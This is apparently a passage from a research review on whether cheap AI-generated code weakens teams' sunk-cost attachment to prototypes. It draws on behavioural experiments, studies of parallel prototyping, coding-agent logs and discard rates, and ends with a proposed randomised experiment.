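| Projects: time already spent | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.18) | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) |

If half of all participants chose the project, an effect of 0.32 would mean that about 66 percent of people who had already invested time chose it, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't. The ticket result held up, though it was smaller. The project result did not, because time had a clear effect, at least as large as that of money. Chambers (2023), who edited the review of the replication, calls the replication's evidence mixed. The project question is much closer to prototyping than the ticket question, so it seems reasonable to expect some sunk-cost effect from days spent on a prototype.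 But both questions asked about imaginary investments, not work that participants had done.

In *Beating Irrationality*, Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012) studied real decisions using records of about 7,000 auctions on a German website that charged a fee for every bid. The more fees people had paid, the more likely they were to make a choice that was irrational given the prices. This effect was about half as strong for people who saved time and effort by letting a program bid for them. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that time and effort add to the sunk-cost effect of money. But people chose whether to use the program, and those who did may have been more careful bidders anyway.

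It also matters how the effect grows with time invested, and the studies that Petrov and colleagues review found different patterns. In a study of 46 people, the value they placed on an outcome rose steadily with the time they had invested. In another study, time had an effect only above a threshold. Suppose a team cuts its build time from ten days to five. If attachment rises steadily with time, the team should become less attached to the result. If attachment appears only after eight days, the cut should remove it, and if it appears after two days, the cut may make no difference.

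Attachment may also depend on the share of a budget already spent. In a 1990 study by Garland, which Herrmann and colleagues describe, people became more willing to put money into a threatened research project as the proportion already spent rose. A team might therefore be more attached to a prototype after spending five days of a six-day budget than after spending ten days of a 60-day budget.

### Prototypes in semester-long projects

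Laboratory tasks poorly show how attachment develops over weeks of work. Yamashita, Zorn and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing influences on design space exploration*, point out that most fixation experiments use simple problems, typically last less than an hour and stop once people have produced ideas. Even Viswanathan and Linsey's experiment took only one session, and participants did not have to develop a paper clip further or persuade a colleague to abandon it.

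Yamashita and colleagues ran a longer study with eight students, who spent twelve weeks designing a Bluetooth speaker and had to submit a full-scale paper model. They concluded that having to build a prototype limited the ideas the students explored. If so, the requirement could narrow people's thinking before they have spent any time on a prototype, which sunk cost can't explain. But both groups of students had to build one, so there was no comparison with students who didn't. The researchers also mainly wanted to learn how to improve the study design.

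In a larger study at Penn State, *The value of prototyping*, Nelson and Menold (2020) followed 32 teams of mechanical engineering students through a 16-week project. They found no significant relationship between the time or money a team put into a prototype and how valuable the team thought it was. The time and money spent also had no significant relationship with the quality of the final design. The journal version, *Between worlds* (2021), covers two courses and reports the same results.

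If each of the 32 teams counts once, a correlation would need to be about 0.35 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Perceived value is also different from attachment, since a team could admit that an expensive prototype taught it little and still refuse to change the design. Teams may also spend the longest on prototypes that keep going wrong, which would lower their opinion of those prototypes and hide any tendency to overvalue effort.

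The study suggests that the timing of a prototype matters. Effective prototyping reduced uncertainty early in the project, which left teams more time for testing and further versions. The most successful teams rated their final prototypes less useful for learning than other teams did, presumably because they had already learned most of what they needed.

### Making several versions before asking for feedback

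A team can also avoid having only one design to defend. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues asked 33 people to design a web advertisement for a magazine. About half had some design experience, but none were professionals. Each person had 10 minutes for each of five prototypes and 15 minutes for a final version.

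The groups differed only in when they received feedback. People in the serial group got a critique after each prototype. People in the parallel group made three prototypes before getting critiques of all three, then made two more and got critiques of both. Each critique consisted of three statements from a list that design professionals had written in advance.

Dow and colleagues then ran all 33 final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days.

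| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million views | 445 | 398 |
| Expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of a person's designs, from 1 to 7 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| People who described the feedback as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

The parallel group did better on every measure, but a simple comparison of total clicks over the whole campaign can't rule out chance. Dow and colleagues' own analysis, which also accounts for participants' scores on a creativity questionnaire, only just reaches significance. The expert ratings also favored the parallel group, though by a modest margin.

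Dow and colleagues think having several designs encourages people to invest in the process of designing rather than in one idea. Criticism of one design is then easier to accept because others remain. One participant in the serial group described improving an idea after each critique and said, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea."

Parallel work also spreads out the sunk cost. A team that spends ten days on one design loses all ten days of work if it drops that design. If it instead spends two days on each of five designs, it loses only two days of work by dropping the worst. Since each design has had the same amount of work, sunk cost gives the team no reason to favour one over another.

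Dow and colleagues didn't measure attachment directly, and the parallel group may have done better for other reasons. Comparing critiques side by side could have taught people more about what makes a good advertisement. Variety doesn't seem to explain the better results. The parallel group's designs may have been more varied because they made three before anyone commented, but people whose designs differed more didn't get significantly more clicks or higher ratings.

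Both groups had the same amount of time, so the experiment can't show whether parallel work shortens an iteration. It probably would where feedback is slow. Suppose each version takes one day to build and each round of user testing takes three days, however many versions the team tests at once. Six versions with five rounds of testing take 6 + 15 = 21 days, while six versions with two rounds take 6 + 6 = 12 days.

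*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports that parallel prototyping had similar benefits on an engineering task, leading to more successful designs, wider exploration and more confidence. In a survey afterwards, participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so a team that tries both methods may not notice which works better.

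## Whether cheap AI-written code weakens the sunk-cost effect

A prototype that took an hour to build should be easier to abandon than one that took two weeks. If people grow more attached to a design as they put more work into it, as some older experiments suggest, teams that build with AI should drop weak versions sooner and try more alternatives.

Weber and colleagues describe a possible example of a weaker sunk-cost effect. Partway through building their document-review program, they rebuilt the entire interface with different software in a few hours, and they note that the old one had taken little effort to build. They argue that a disposable rewrite can now take as little effort as reusing old code. But one person was both developer and user, so nobody else had to agree to the change. We also can't know whether they would have kept the old interface if it had taken two weeks to build.

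The German auction study is a distant parallel to AI-assisted coding. Herrmann and colleagues conclude from it that handing work to software can reduce the sunk-cost effect, but their bidders chose whether to do so.

### Replacing code instead of maintaining it

*Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) applies a similar argument to finished software. Programmers normally keep a working program for years and modify it as needs change. Coding agents could instead write a new version each time, working from requirements, tests and other records that outlast the old code. Treude calls this regeneration, and calls code disposable once regeneration is a routine alternative to maintenance.

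The main attraction of replacing old code is that it accumulates shortcuts and patches, known as technical debt. Having an agent write a clean version may take less work than having it work around the debt and perhaps add to it. Treude quotes the programmer Chad Fowler: "When code is cheap to generate, preserving it at all costs becomes irrational." Preserving code at all costs was always irrational, but replacing it is the better choice more often when new code is easy to generate.

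Replacing old code takes more work than writing the new version. Someone still has to check the new code, connect it to other systems and move existing data across. Old code can also contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. In Treude's imagined example, programmers once added a rule for retrying failed transactions after something went wrong, but never documented or tested it. An agent later replaces the code and leaves the rule out, and the new version still passes every test.

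The published examples are encouraging but limited. In one that Treude cites, Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the 37 checks, but the records behind them took up 805 lines, 3.4 times as many as the module. In another, a team replaced 86 connected services, roughly half a million lines of code, with a single program written by agents. The team had to throw away the first set of AI-written tests because they checked nothing. Treude says neither example establishes that regeneration is reliably safe or cheaper than maintenance.

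Maintenance may also be getting easier. Treude describes an informal experiment in which an agent processed 83 percent less text to make the same change after a 17,000-line file was reorganised.

Most of the other difficulties of replacing code are minor for an early prototype, which has few users, little data to move and few lessons from past failures. A team could, however, become attached to its written requirements and tests instead. If it spends a week on them, it can delete the code without much regret, but dropping the idea would still mean giving up a week's work.

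### Tokens, effort and polish

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the sunk cost was the AI use itself. The researchers surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and separately observed 14 as they built a small web application with their own AI tools. The sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and an interview immediately followed each one.

One of the 14, a recent graduate who had trained at a coding bootcamp, accepted code despite doubting it. AI companies often measure and charge for use in tokens, which are small units of text. "If I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted," said the developer, who planned to fix any bugs later.

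This reason is clearly sunk-cost thinking, though keeping the code may have been sensible if repairing it took less work than replacing it.

One case can show that this happens, but not how often. Latif and colleagues first write that "participants" accepted code for this reason, but later attribute the explanation to this developer alone. In their survey, they asked what people spent on AI, not whether past spending made them keep code they doubted. About 40 percent of respondents paid for at least part of their AI use themselves, and Latif and colleagues suspect that token costs affect behaviour more in Bangladesh than where AI takes up a smaller share of income. The developer also had less than an hour to finish an application while two researchers watched, which is another reason to accept doubtful code.

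How people pay for AI could also matter. The students in Neves and colleagues' study had a flat-rate subscription, so throwing away a coding agent's output wouldn't have wasted any money.

Even with metered use, the cost is often small. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. When agents wrote virtually all the code, every 100 lines that developers saved to the project cost a median of $2.71 and took a median of 10.7 minutes. At that rate, a 1,000-line prototype would cost about $27 and take a little under two hours. That is far less than two weeks of a programmer's time, which supports the hopeful argument that cheap code weakens the sunk-cost effect.

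But those two hours don't include all the thinking that goes into a prototype. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a sunk-cost effect for mental effort. Planning, writing prompts, checking the results and spending days on unsatisfying tweaks all take effort, even if the AI produces each version in minutes. A team could therefore become attached to the twentieth version even if it would have easily let go of the first.

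A prototype's appearance can also protect it from criticism. Cito and Bork write that stakeholders have long struggled not to treat a prototype with a polished interface as a finished product. According to Weber and colleagues, sketches used to invite bolder criticism because polish suggested that the design was settled. Now that a working prototype can take as little effort as a sketch, they suggest that teams build the real thing but mark it as provisional. Like the sunk-cost effect, polish can keep a team from dropping a weak design, but it can also influence someone who put no work into the prototype.

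A team might try to avoid its own bias by asking an AI model whether to continue. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, however the researchers worded the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave another model, Jev, an investment question from Arkes and Blumer. In all 2,000 answers, Jev declined to invest, but earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points. Neither test involved a real prototype or a team that had to decide whether to follow the advice.

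### How much AI-written code people throw away

Developers discard a lot of AI-written code. In the September 2026 version of the SWE-chat data, which covers almost 18,000 sessions, 59.4 percent of agent-written code ended up in commits, and developers deleted most of the rest.

*LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 professional developers between March and July 2023, when most of them were using ChatGPT. Eight said they threw away more than half of the generated code, two said about half, and six said they rarely threw any away.

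Neither source measures how readily people abandon a prototype, so these figures don't show whether people get attached to AI-written code. SWE-chat counts the lines that survive until a commit. If a developer commits a prototype and abandons it the next day, all of its lines still count as having survived. SWE-chat also counts lines as discarded when a developer rewrites a clumsy function before committing it, even if the design stays the same.

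The data also leave out many of the most relevant cases, in which someone tried an idea and dropped it. When a developer abandons everything an agent produced in a session, the log never reaches the public repository, so Baumann and colleagues can't count that session. They say this probably makes agents look more efficient than they are.

The evidence also lacks a comparison with handwritten code. One of Tabarsi and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at a company with fewer than ten people, attributed the waste to prototyping: "I throw away a lot of code, no matter what." He sometimes rejected ChatGPT's code because he valued being familiar with his own way of doing things, at times more than code quality. Discarding AI-written code can therefore reflect a developer's attachment to his own way of working.

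The trend in SWE-chat shows that discards are a misleading measure of attachment. The share of agents' code that was discarded fell from about 56 percent in the April 2026 version to about 41 percent by September. It seems unlikely that developers became that much more attached to AI-written code in five months. The agents probably improved, and the number of repositories more than tripled, which changed whose work the data covered.

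Developers also kept 65 percent of the code when agents wrote virtually all of it, compared with 56 percent when developers and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the code may have been better suited to the task, or people may have checked it less carefully.

### Cheaper rebuilding without a weaker bias

Even a perfect count of abandoned prototypes wouldn't show whether the sunk-cost effect had weakened, because AI-written code also makes the next version less work to build. Switching to another design is then the better choice more often, so a team with the same bias will switch more often too.

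Suppose a team has ten prototypes and has thought of a better design for each. The better designs would be worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 days of work more than the prototypes they would replace. An unbiased team switches whenever this gain is larger than the time needed to build the new design. A biased team switches only when the gain is larger than the build time plus its attachment to the old prototype, which we can also measure in days of work.

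Each new design takes six days to build by hand. An unbiased team would therefore replace the four prototypes with gains of 7, 8, 9 and 10 days. A team with two days of attachment needs a gain of more than eight days, so it replaces only two. Building a new design with AI takes one day.

| Situation | Cost of new design | Attachment | Prototypes replaced | Unbiased team would replace | Wrongly kept |
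|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 days | 2 days | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| With AI, same attachment | 1 day | 2 days | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| With AI, weaker attachment | 1 day | Half a day | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| With AI, stronger attachment | 1 day | 4 days | 5 | 9 | 4 |

With the same attachment, the team replaces seven prototypes instead of two but still wrongly keeps two. If its attachment doubles, it still replaces more than twice as many prototypes as it did when coding by hand, but it also wrongly keeps twice as many. The team replaces more prototypes in all three AI cases, so we can't tell from that count alone which case describes a real team.

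The hopeful argument could still be right. If the team feels a third of a day of attachment for every day it has spent, a six-day prototype produces two days of attachment and a one-day prototype produces a third of a day. With the gains in this example, a third of a day is too little to cause any mistakes. The team would be just as prone to count past work but would have less of it to count. This assumes that attachment depends on time spent building and shrinks in proportion to it, which the experiments before AI don't establish.

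Even if the sunk-cost effect stayed as strong as ever, teams could try more designs because rebuilding would take less work. But they would still need some protection against the bias, such as agreeing before a test what result would make them stop.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure the bias, researchers would have to vary what people have already spent while holding constant what they still have to spend. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025), a study outside software, shows how to do this with money. In one of its experiments, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid task that involved counting zeros. Buyers knew beforehand that the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but the researchers drew the actual price at random after the purchase, so it couldn't affect who took part or suggest that the task was worth more.

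People who paid the highest price worked about 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid the lowest, on a task that took 13.8 minutes on average. The effect was small (0.09 standard deviations), and the evidence for it is weak, with a p-value of 0.054 even on a one-sided test.

In a version for prototypes, everyone could first build a small application with the same AI tool. They would know in advance that a random draw after the build would decide whether it cost them $1 or $10 of their earnings. They would then see disappointing results from a user test and choose between revising the prototype and building a different design. Before they chose, a second draw would decide whether the different design would take 10 minutes or an hour to build. Revising the prototype would take the same amount of time for everyone.

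The table gives invented results for the share of people who switch to the different design.

| Price of the first prototype | New design takes 10 minutes | New design takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 80% | 50% |
| $10 | 70% | 40% |

Among people facing the same future costs (each column), the higher past price lowers switching by 10 percentage points, which is the sunk-cost effect. Among people who have paid the same amount (each row), the quicker rebuild raises it by 30 points.

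AI usually reduces both the work that goes into a prototype and the time a rebuild takes. Records from real teams would therefore tend to compare prototypes that took a lot of work and were slow to rebuild with ones that took little work and were quick to rebuild. In this example, switching would rise from 40 to 80 percent, and no one could tell from the records that only a quarter of the rise came from having put less work into the prototype.

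Researchers should vary past work as well as money. They could randomly assign some people an extra hour of setup chores that don't improve the prototype or teach them anything about the design. It would be harder to test whether AI-written code itself feels easier to abandon, because people building by hand and people using AI would have to spend the same time and money, end up with equally good prototypes, and face the same future costs.

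The experiment would need roughly 375 people at each price to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point difference in the table. If the effect were as small as the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found, it would need about 1,900 at each price.

Two searches of a preprint archive and one web search found no experiment of this kind with AI-built prototypes.
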